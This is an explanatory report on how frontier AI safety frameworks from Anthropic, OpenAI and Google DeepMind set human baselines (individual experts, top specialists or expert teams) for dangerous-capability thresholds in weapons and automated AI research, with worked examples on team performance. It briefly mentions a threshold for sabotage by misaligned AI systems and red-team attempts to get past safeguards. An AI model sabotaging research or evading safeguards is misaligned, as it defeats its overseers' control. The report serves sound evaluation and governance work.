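# Choosing human baselines for dangerous capability thresholds: individual experts or expert teams

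## What is a human baseline, and what does a capability threshold do with it?

A human baseline is the measured or assumed human performance with which evaluators compare an AI model's performance. The leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which link levels of AI capability to required safeguards. Most of these frameworks describe the levels by reference to people, such as a novice whom a model helps, an expert whom it matches, or a team whose work it takes over. Teams often outperform their individual members, so a model can exceed an individual baseline but fall short of a team baseline. The choice between the two can decide whether a company has to strengthen its safeguards.

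### Frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

A framework must specify when a model is dangerous enough to call for action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, compares the main options. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm, much as aviation regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but nobody yet has the data to estimate these reliably for AI. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Most frameworks use capability thresholds because developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk.

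The tests are known as dangerous capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting them. They ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" a capability, meaning that the model almost certainly has it, and which would "rule out" it. Companies began running these tests voluntarily, but the EU AI Act now mandates evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*).

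In a hypothetical example, a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model "troubleshoots laboratory experiments as well as an expert". The developer writes a test of 100 questions and pays ten specialists to take it. Their median score is 40, and the best of them scores 60. Five of them then work together on a second set of equally hard questions and score 70. Last year's model scored 25, and the developer released it with ordinary safeguards. This year's model scores 50.

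The same model, given the same test, can fall on either side of the threshold depending on what "an expert" means. If it means the median specialist, the new model has crossed the threshold, and the company must add safeguards before release, such as stronger protection against theft and filters that block hazardous requests. If it means the best specialist, the model has not crossed the threshold, and the company may release it without adding those safeguards. A framework that refers to "a team of experts" has the same ambiguity.

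### Baseline, control condition, assumed actor

The specialists in the example provide a baseline. A framework and its evidence also involve people in two other ways, and "expert team" means something different in each.

When an expert team serves as the baseline, the team and the model take the test separately, and the evaluators compare the team's 70 points with the model's 50.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, and researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. The group without the model is the control condition, and uplift is the increase in what people can do when they have the model. To use expert teams as the control, researchers need many teams, some with the model and some without. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the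 performance of people alone, and allows either individuals or groups in both the numerator and the denominator. If expert teams in the invented example go from 70 to 77 with the model and novices go from 10 to 45, the ratio is 1.1 for the teams and 4.5 for the novices. So a model can perform well below an expert team and add little to the team's performance, yet still raise a novice above the typical expert.

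Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. In the example, it scores 50, which is more than the novices score with its help. This suggests that the novices mostly copy its answers and lose a few in doing so. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) separately measured experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models alone.

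The third place is the assumed actor, the person or group that might misuse the model. A threshold about "significant help to an expert team" assumes a team in this role even if nobody tests one. Researchers cannot recruit real malicious actors, and practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described using students, professionals or domain experts as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from an adversary's. The size of the danger also depends on who the actor is. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting support, whereas organised groups can pool skills and facilities to act on the information. States start with more capability and may gain proportionally less, though a modest gain by a state could matter more. The review therefore recommends separate uplift figures for each kind of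 user.

Companies often use a baseline from one group to judge the risk from another. For example, a threshold may concern novices while the evidence comes from a comparison with experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) argues that if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on key technical tasks, a lack of expertise still holds the novice back. On this view, the performance of human experts, especially people with doctorates in fields such as virology, is "a natural threshold for ruling out risk". The paper acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only when capabilities approach expert level. The argument leaves open how skilled the experts in the baseline should be and how many there should be.

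### The ladder of baselines

The candidates form a rough ladder, from one untrained person to an institution. The scores in the table belong to the invented example.

| Baseline | Who it is | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A person without training in the field | 10 |
| Typical expert | The median performer among people qualified in the field | 40 |
| Top expert | One of the few best performers in the field | 60 |
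| Nominal group | Several people who work separately and whose answers the evaluators pool afterwards, by a stated rule | Depends on the rule |
| Interacting team | Several people who work on the task together, sharing information and dividing the work | 70 |
| Whole organisation | Many teams with their equipment, money and accumulated know-how | No test of this kind applies |

The pooling rule for a nominal group can change its score greatly. If five typical experts each have a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will have the right answer on 1 − 0.6⁵ of the questions, or about 92%. If the evaluators instead count a question as solved only when at least three of the five have the right answer, the group solves about 32%, which is worse than one typical expert alone. Real experts tend to miss the same hard questions, so the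 gap is narrower in practice. The first rule is also realistic only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the five, which is often the difficult part of real work. The ladder therefore ranks baselines by the people and resources behind them, and a higher place does not guarantee a higher score.

Earlier schemes for grading AI compare it only with individuals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a well-known one that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its lowest level is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, and the next three are at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A model at the 99th percentile matches the top expert in the table above, but half of the table's levels are higher.

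### How evaluators build a baseline

Even after evaluators choose a place on the ladder, the baseline score can depend heavily on the testing conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models the same questions about images. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Image questions are far from weapons or hacking, but the lesson still applies, because evaluators of dangerous capabilities make the same sort of choices, and more of them.

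A human baseline starts with recruiting participants. For *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark of biology tasks, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work and two years of programming, and ended up with between 9 and 13 usable results per task. Samples this small are common, and they can make it hard to tell whether a model outperforms experts. In a made-up model report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a model that scored 65% would be neither clearly above nor clearly below them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues about rigorous human baselines, which recommends that evaluators calculate in advance how many participants they need to detect a difference.

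A human baseline also depends on how well the experts' specialties match the questions. A virologist is an expert in some areas of virology and has only general knowledge of the rest. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, matched each participant's field to the subdomain of the questions, so that a low human score would not merely reflect a choice of the wrong specialist. Matching is fair to the experts, but it also raises the baseline. If every question goes to someone who works on that subject, the combined score describes a panel of specialists, and no single member could reproduce it across the whole test.

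Pay and time affect how hard people try and how far they get. Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each finished task and set a limit of five hours. Their participants spent 175 hours on 34 scored attempts, or roughly five hours each, which suggests that many reached the limit. Average scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1. It is hard to tell how much these low scores reflect difficult tasks and how much they reflect a short deadline and pay of about $40 an hour. McCaslin and colleagues warn that weakly motivated or hurried participants produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) allowed much more time in *TasteVal*, which tested skill in designing AI experiments. They paid each of their 24 experts for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task, then gave them the same budget as the models,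 up to 120 hours of clock time and 40 hours of computing.

Studies usually let baseline participants use any tool except AI. The 11 researchers who took part in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein-design work, had web search, a command line and specialist software, and installed browser extensions that blocked AI-generated search results. Liu and colleagues checked screenshots for the same purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the human has AI help. A baseline of experts without AI is increasingly unlike how people work, but updating the baseline as tools change can create what one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each model looks like a small step beyond the last reference point while the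 absolute level of capability keeps rising.

The last choice is the statistic, which can move a baseline to a different place on the ladder without anyone saying so. A mean or a median describes the typical expert. The two can differ considerably in a small group, and Liu and colleagues use the median in their main claim but the mean in their chart. A percentile locates the model within the field, as in the finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts, and three on average, work separately on each task, and used the best result as the baseline. They call this an expert baseline, but it is a nominal group with the rule "keep the best". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still beat this demanding baseline, reaching the same scores with less than half of the computing.

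Readers can correct for such choices only if the evaluators disclose them. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard under which a developer that uses a human baseline would report the number of participants, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It would also give their scores with a measure of uncertainty, explain any difference between the human test and the model's test, and describe the time, resources and incentives. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a panel of specialists who agree on what score would be worrying. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed baseline can meet it if the report describes it fully. Even so, it requires much more than is customary in AI research. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports on image benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline and about 28 others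 gave a human score without the number of participants.

Nothing in this list prevents evaluators from testing teams, but teams require more participants. The 9 to 13 participants whom Liu and colleagues had for each task would make only two or three teams of four, too few for a usable average. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. McCaslin and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to imitate the conditions of potential threat actors where they can. If those actors work in groups, a baseline of experts working alone with a five-hour limit is a convenient substitute for measuring what such groups can do.

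For some years, models scored below individual experts on biology tests, and companies could use that gap to help rule out serious risk. METR reports that models now outperform experts on most of these tests. One response is to treat the threshold as crossed and apply the safeguards. Another is to raise the baseline to a top expert or an expert team, on the argument that one expert's knowledge was never enough to cause a catastrophe. A threshold that is too low burdens legitimate scientists with restrictions that protect nobody, but raising it too far leaves a dangerous model without safeguards until it can match a whole team.

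## Which humans do the companies' thresholds name?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to people in some of their thresholds, but they refer to different kinds of people in different roles. A threshold may include an assumed actor, a baseline, or both.

The frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version of the year, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached its second version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

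| Threshold | Who appears in it | Role | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Assumed actor | No date given |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team; one of a small number (e.g. hundreds) of world-leading specialists | The team is the assumed actor, the specialist the baseline | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
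| Anthropic: automated research | The company's entire set of research scientists and engineers | Baseline | Their cost, within a factor of 5 |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Assumed actor | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work alone | Assumed actor | No date given |
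| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High and Critical | Nobody | None | The defences of the target |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers; a mid-career research engineer | The researchers receive the help, the engineer is the baseline | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Baseline | Alternatively, the pace of progress in 2024 |
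| Google DeepMind: misuse | Actors described by their resources | Assumed actor | Expected harm |
| Google DeepMind: automated research | "Any team of researchers at Google" | Baseline | The team's own work |

### Known weapons: people with some training

For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI both assume an actor with a little technical training. Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic effect. OpenAI's equivalent is High, the lower of its two levels, which covers meaningful help that enables "novice" actors to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This matters for uplift trials because a biology graduate might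 succeed at a task with a model's help even if people without any scientific training fail with the same model.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave evaluators more detail. It assumed attackers with funding, up to a year of time and no specialised expertise at the start, and compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. This is nearly the design of a trial, with a time limit and a control condition. The current threshold for known weapons describes the same kind of people but omits the time limit and the control condition.

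Anthropic's phrase "individuals or groups" also doesn't specify the number of people. Anthropic pairs each threshold with a recommendation for the whole industry. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A few graduates working together are therefore within the threshold, although Anthropic doesn't specify how many people make a small team. OpenAI writes only of "actors", which could mean one person or several.

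Neither threshold contains an expert baseline, but the evidence used to assess models does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety tests, lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) among the evaluations for known weapons. The VCT has 322 questions about troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model reaches the average score of the experts who took the test, 0.221 out of 1. A model at that level has more of the relevant knowledge than the assumed actor, but the score doesn't measure how much of that knowledge a graduate could use in a laboratory.

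### Novel weapons: from helping a team to replacing a specialist

The people named in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons have changed several times. In March 2025, according to its version history, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the state programmes with a broader group of threat actors, giving expert-backed teams as an example. Version 3.3, from May, rewrote the threshold to refer to the specialist such a team might lack, and version 3.4 keeps that wording.

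| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed actor | Threat actors, for example expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model has to do | Significantly help | Substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Part of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment |
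| World without the model | Not described | Only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Severity | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained no human baseline. An evaluator would have compared a team using the model with the same team without it and judged whether the difference was significant. Version 3.3 uses a top expert as the baseline. Its threshold mentions a team, but only as the group assumed to be using the model. The evaluator now judges whether the model lets the team do what it could otherwise do only by recruiting such an expert.

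In a hypothetical case, a well-funded team would need six years to finish a project without AI. A model cuts this to two years, but the team still has to recruit a leading specialist for one stage. The model could cross the threshold in version 3.0 because it has significantly helped the team, but it does not cross the one in version 3.3 because the team still needs the specialist.

Anthropic said it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what it had always intended, and added that its past arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on that system card. He called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and therefore a weakening of the policy, since help no longer counts unless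 it replaces a world-leading specialist. He also doubted that lacking such a specialist is the only obstacle that matters. He thought that many smaller barriers together protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists.

Mowshowitz is right about the kind of help that counts, but "strictly" goes too far because Anthropic has lowered the bar on severity. The old threshold concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one starts at damage comparable to it. If a model let a team do without a specialist in making a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, it would cross only the new threshold.

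Anthropic's claim that its old arguments carry over is also open to doubt. The company had judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did not cross the threshold because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and "hypothesis triage" (deciding which ideas to pursue). Those limitations are good reasons to think that a model can't replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think that it can't significantly help an expert-backed team, whose members can supply the judgment themselves. The two sides disagree about what stops teams from developing novel weapons. If the barrier is rare expertise, a model that merely saves teams time does little harm, and the new wording rightly excludes it. If the barrier is many ordinary difficulties, a model could remove most of them and remain below the threshold.

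The phrase "one of a small number" also needs interpretation. Anthropic suggests "hundreds" in a footnote but does not explain whether this means hundreds in the world across all the relevant fields or hundreds in each, and a narrow speciality may have only a few dozen leading people. The footnotes describe the team more clearly. Anthropic wants to consider "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors", and gives a budget and a level of education, so an evaluator could recruit people who match. Recruiting the specialists would be much harder, but a trial would ideally need them too, because some teams would get the model and others would get the specialist.

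The evidence so far comes from simpler comparisons. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic says its biological and chemical tests measure whether the model's outputs are comparable to those of "a top-tier research team or specialized laboratory". But one of the two tests related to novel weapons, a biological sequence modelling and design task, compares the model with 57 individuals. Dyno Therapeutics had tested them since 2018, drawing on the leading edge of the American job market for people who combine machine learning and biology. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours. Anthropic compares the model's average with the group's 75th percentile and then with its best performer.

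In this assessment, the threshold refers to a team with a missing specialist, the method description refers to a research team or laboratory, and the data come from individual job candidates. The best of 57 strong candidates is a demanding baseline for a short task, but the threshold concerns a whole weapons programme, which takes far longer. Anthropic itself calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator. It ran no uplift trials on Opus 4.8 because it judged the model less capable overall than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also acknowledges in the system card that it is uncertain how far the model might accelerate actors who already have the expertise, whom the new wording leaves out.

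A model can cross one of the two weapons thresholds without crossing the other. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, placed it above the threshold for known weapons and below the one for novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background but could not replace rare expert talent.

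### OpenAI's expert

At the Critical level for biology and chemistry, OpenAI also turns from novices to skilled people. Its threshold covers a model that can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI assumes that the person using the model is already an expert and needs further help, whereas Anthropic assumes a team that lacks only expertise. A model that was useful only to world-leading specialists could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

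OpenAI does not define "expert" in the threshold. If someone with a recent PhD in a relevant field qualifies, the threshold covers a large population. If only leading specialists qualify, the population is small, but they need less help, so a weaker model might be enough to cross the threshold. A more skilled assumed actor can therefore make a threshold easier to reach, whereas a more skilled baseline makes it harder to reach.

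A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

The vagueness matters more at this level because the consequences are severe. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic's own plan for a model that crosses its novel-weapons threshold is milder. It would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and develop policy recommendations for detecting such threats early. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt measures strong enough to stop even well-resourced and well-staffed actors, but does not commit to adopting them alone.

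### Automated research: a company's own staff

In thresholds for AI research, the people are mostly the companies' own employees, and they serve as the baseline. Their role differs from that in other thresholds because the companies worry more about the research itself than about a malicious user. A model that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner.

Anthropic's 2024 policy included a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In March 2025 the company separated this from a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems scale up. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would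 like. Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, dropped the entry-level threshold and referred instead to automating or dramatically accelerating the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". The risk of sabotage by less capable models is covered by a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems, which describes access and autonomy and has no human baseline.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the research threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This baseline is close to the top of the ladder, above any single team, because the models would also have to do the work that connects the teams, such as choosing research directions and dividing up computing power. The cost limit matters because a model that could do all this at twenty times the price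 would not yet change much.

The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which together give a ninefold (3 × 3) "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) scaleup. A model that doubled every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

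Anthropic has also changed the point of comparison. Version 3.0 set the threshold at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, the doubled rate must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. If human-driven progress slowed by half and AI made up the loss, the overall rate would stay constant and the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI had doubled the progress people could make without it. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress, which a constant rate doesn't clearly indicate.

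This second route does not require comparing a model with a person, and it can be based on expectations. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, that it had met the threshold.

OpenAI bases its High threshold on a single employee but measures the effect across its whole research staff. A model reaches High when its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. The threshold is hard to place on the ladder because adding one good engineer per researcher amounts to adding a second workforce as large as the first. A test in which the model matches one engineer on one task would be relevant evidence, but the threshold depends on the effect of hundreds of people having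 such an assistant at once, and some of them may have little work to give it.

For Critical, OpenAI again offers two tests. The first, which it treats as an early sign, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI does not specify whether "superhuman" means better than the best individual scientist or better than any group of scientists, and those two standards could be far apart. The second, a later sign, is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and its example of the shortened time is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. This test requires a fivefold acceleration where Anthropic requires a doubling, though OpenAI's High level is meant to come earlier and requires no measured rate.

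Google DeepMind's automation level uses a baseline between a single employee and the whole staff: "any team of researchers at Google". "Any" most naturally means that the model would have to be able to do the work of even the strongest team. This is the clearest team baseline in the three frameworks. Anthropic's wording about large, top-tier teams comes close, but its detailed test refers to the entire staff.

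The people the safeguards are meant to stop can be quite different from the people named in the threshold. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against any user or team of users, including those backed by the most powerful states, and against malicious insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic's human baseline for its own testers is a large nominal group made up of everyone in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders who find weaknesses. It plans to make its internal attempts to get past its safeguards more successful than the "collective abilities" of that group.

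### Thresholds without a level of human skill

OpenAI defines dangerous cyber capabilities by the target instead of the attacker. A model reaches High if it can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal. Evaluators therefore don't have to choose which hacker to use as the baseline, but they must decide which test networks are as well defended as real ones. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, an omission that Mowshowitz criticises, and the company assesses those capabilities separately.

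Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels by expected harm and the actors' resources, without specifying a level of human skill. Resources are easier to describe than expertise and can partly substitute for it, since an organisation with money can hire experts. But two groups with the same budget may differ greatly in what they know, and the less knowledgeable one has more to gain from a model. Expected harm is closer to what society cares about than a test score is, but much harder to estimate. To find out how much the model helps, evaluators would probably still have to recruit people of a particular skill level, and they would have to choose that level themselves because the framework doesn't.

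Legislators have left that choice to the companies too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds, but does not prescribe a human baseline. Its only reference to human skill is in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't define the expert, and the phrase describes the quality of the help, not who receives it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, but may choose which people, if any, to compare a model with.

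### What counts as "without AI"

A threshold based on how much a model helps people requires a baseline without that model, and the companies have chosen baselines from different years. OpenAI compares its novices with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline assumes access only to the best AI models of 2023, which already included GPT-4. Another convention is to use a baseline with no generative AI, whatever the year.

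The choice of baseline date can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that a group completes 20 of 100 steps in a project with the tools of 2021, 30 with the best models of 2023, 55 with last year's model, and 60 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 40 steps measured against 2021, 30 against 2023, and only 5 against last year. A fixed date prevents the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases add up without any one of them crossing the threshold. But it also allows a new model to count as dangerous when it adds almost nothing to what people can already get elsewhere.

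A trial can only approximate the conditions of 2021, because researchers can block AI tools but can't easily remove the databases, software and published papers that have appeared since. A control group in 2026 is therefore better equipped than OpenAI's definition allows for, so the trial may understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. The participants have also changed, in ways that could raise or lower the control group's score. A graduate who has spent several years studying with AI may have learned more than a graduate of 2021, or may be less used to working without it.

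## When do teams outperform individuals, and by how much?

How much a team baseline exceeds an individual baseline depends mostly on the task. Five people can search an archive almost five times as fast as one person, but if a question requires knowledge that none of them has, they may get no closer to an answer than one of them would alone. The psychologist Ivan Steiner developed the standard account of this difference in 1966 and 1972. His rule is that a team's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses (as stated in Jorgensen, *Group Size*, 1973). Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they combined their abilities and time in the best way for the task. Process losses are how far they fall short of that potential when they work together.

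### Task types and process loss

Steiner classified tasks by how the members' contributions combine, because that determines the team's potential.

| Task type | How contributions combine | The team's potential | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | They add up | More than the best member alone | Searching thousands of documents |
| Compensatory | They average out | Better than most members | Estimating an unknown quantity |
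| Disjunctive | One right answer is enough | As good as the best member | Solving a riddle |
| Conjunctive | Everyone has to succeed | As good as the weakest member | Crossing a glacier roped together |
| Discretionary | The team decides | Depends on the decision | Writing a research plan |

The teaching notes in the University of Oregon's *Task performance* qualify two of these types. On a disjunctive task, the team has to recognise its best member. On a conjunctive task, the weakest member matters less if the team can give each person a part of the work that suits them.

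Process losses come from coordination and motivation. People wait for each other, repeat each other's work, and can't share an idea in a discussion while somebody else is talking. They may also try less hard when others share the task. For example, people pull less hard on a rope in a group than they do alone.

A team with a process loss can still do much better than an individual. Suppose that five people can each check 20 documents an hour, so their potential is 100. If they spend a quarter of the hour dividing up the documents and comparing notes, they check only 75, still far more than one person's 20. If the same five people try to solve a riddle, their potential is only that of their best member, so any process loss makes the team do worse than that person would alone.

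Large projects usually mix these types of task. Collecting data is mostly additive, and finding out why an experiment failed is mostly disjunctive. The project as a whole may be conjunctive, because one failed stage can ruin it.

### What a nominal group can achieve

Even without teamwork, five people are more likely than one to include somebody who knows the answer. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) calculates how much of a team's advantage comes from this.

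Let p be the probability that one person solves a problem. That person fails with probability 1 − p. If n people work separately and their failures are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Lorge and Solomon applied this formula to an experiment from about twenty years earlier, in which Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 people working alone and to five groups of four. The groups did much better, which Shaw attributed to interaction between their members. On a puzzle about ferrying three couples across a river, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded (14%). From this, the formula predicts a 46% success rate for groups of four. The actual rate was 60% (3 of 5), but chance could easily produce that difference. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, the predicted rate was 33% and the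 actual rate was 40%. No individual solved the third puzzle, about missionaries and cannibals, so the formula predicts that no group would, but 3 of the 5 groups did. Having more people can explain much of the apparent benefit of interaction, though five groups are too few to detect a moderate benefit.

When individual scores are low, the chance that at least one team member has the right answer can be much higher than any one expert's chance. For example, experts averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). If each of five experts has a 22% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will have the right answer to 1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71% of the questions, more than three times the individual average.

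That figure falls sharply if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose half the questions are impossible for everyone, and each expert has a 44% chance on the rest. The individual average is still 22%. The nominal group solves 1 − 0.56⁵ = 94% of the questions that anyone can solve, which is only 47% of the whole test.

The group does worse because the experts' errors are no longer independent. When all questions are equally hard, one expert's failure doesn't change the next expert's chance of success. When half the questions are impossible, a failure makes it more likely that the question is one of them, so the next expert's chance of answering it drops from 22% to about 16%. The formula ignores this drop and therefore overstates how much each extra person helps.

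Specialisation has the opposite effect. Suppose the test covers five fields equally, and each expert has a 90% chance of success in their own field and a 5% chance in the other four. The average is again 22%, but the nominal group reaches 92% because someone in it nearly always knows the field.

| What the five experts know | Average individual score | At least one of the five is right |
|---|---|---|
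| All know the answers to the same 22% of questions | 22% | 22% |
| Half the questions are impossible, and each has a 44% chance on the rest | 22% | 47% |
| Each has an independent 22% chance on every question | 22% | 71% |
| Each has a 90% chance in one field and 5% in the other four | 22% | 92% |

Evaluators can't work out a team baseline from the average individual score alone. If they keep each expert's answer to each question, they can repeatedly draw five experts at random, count the questions that at least one of them answered correctly, and find the typical count. But this requires several experts to attempt every question, including questions outside their specialties.

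Adding people to a group that has to settle on one answer can make it less accurate. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) used two simple mathematical models in which people can rely on several cues, some of which they share. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments. In the rest, accuracy peaked at a limited and often small group size, because the randomness of a small group sometimes keeps it from following misleading shared information.

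### Specialists on a project with several steps

The gain from a team can be much larger when a task has several steps and every step has to succeed. Suppose a project has five steps and a generalist has a 50% chance of completing each one. The generalist completes the project with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A team with a different specialist for each step, each with a 90% chance of success, completes it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each specialist is less than twice as likely as the generalist to complete a step, but the team is about 19 times as likely to complete the project.

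Having more generalists helps much less if they work separately. Five generalists who each attempt the whole project have a 15% chance that at least one of them finishes. If they cooperate at every step, and the whole team moves on as soon as one member succeeds, their chance rises to 85%, which is higher than that of the five specialists. Lorge and Solomon proposed a model of this kind, in which a group pools its abilities at each stage of a problem:

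P(group) = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] × … ,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are one person's chances at each stage. They noticed that 13 of Shaw's 21 individuals had made an error on the first move of the river puzzle, but none of the five groups had. They then treated the puzzle as having two stages and assumed that 15% of people could solve both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. The model predicts a success rate of 61% for groups of four, and the actual rate was 60%. But Lorge and Solomon chose two of those percentages to fit the result, so the match shows only that pooling by stages is a possible explanation.

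The 85% for cooperating generalists also depends on the generous assumptions that the team knows at once whether a step has succeeded and that its members' failures are independent. If a step requires knowledge that none of the generalists has, five of them are no more likely to complete it than one.

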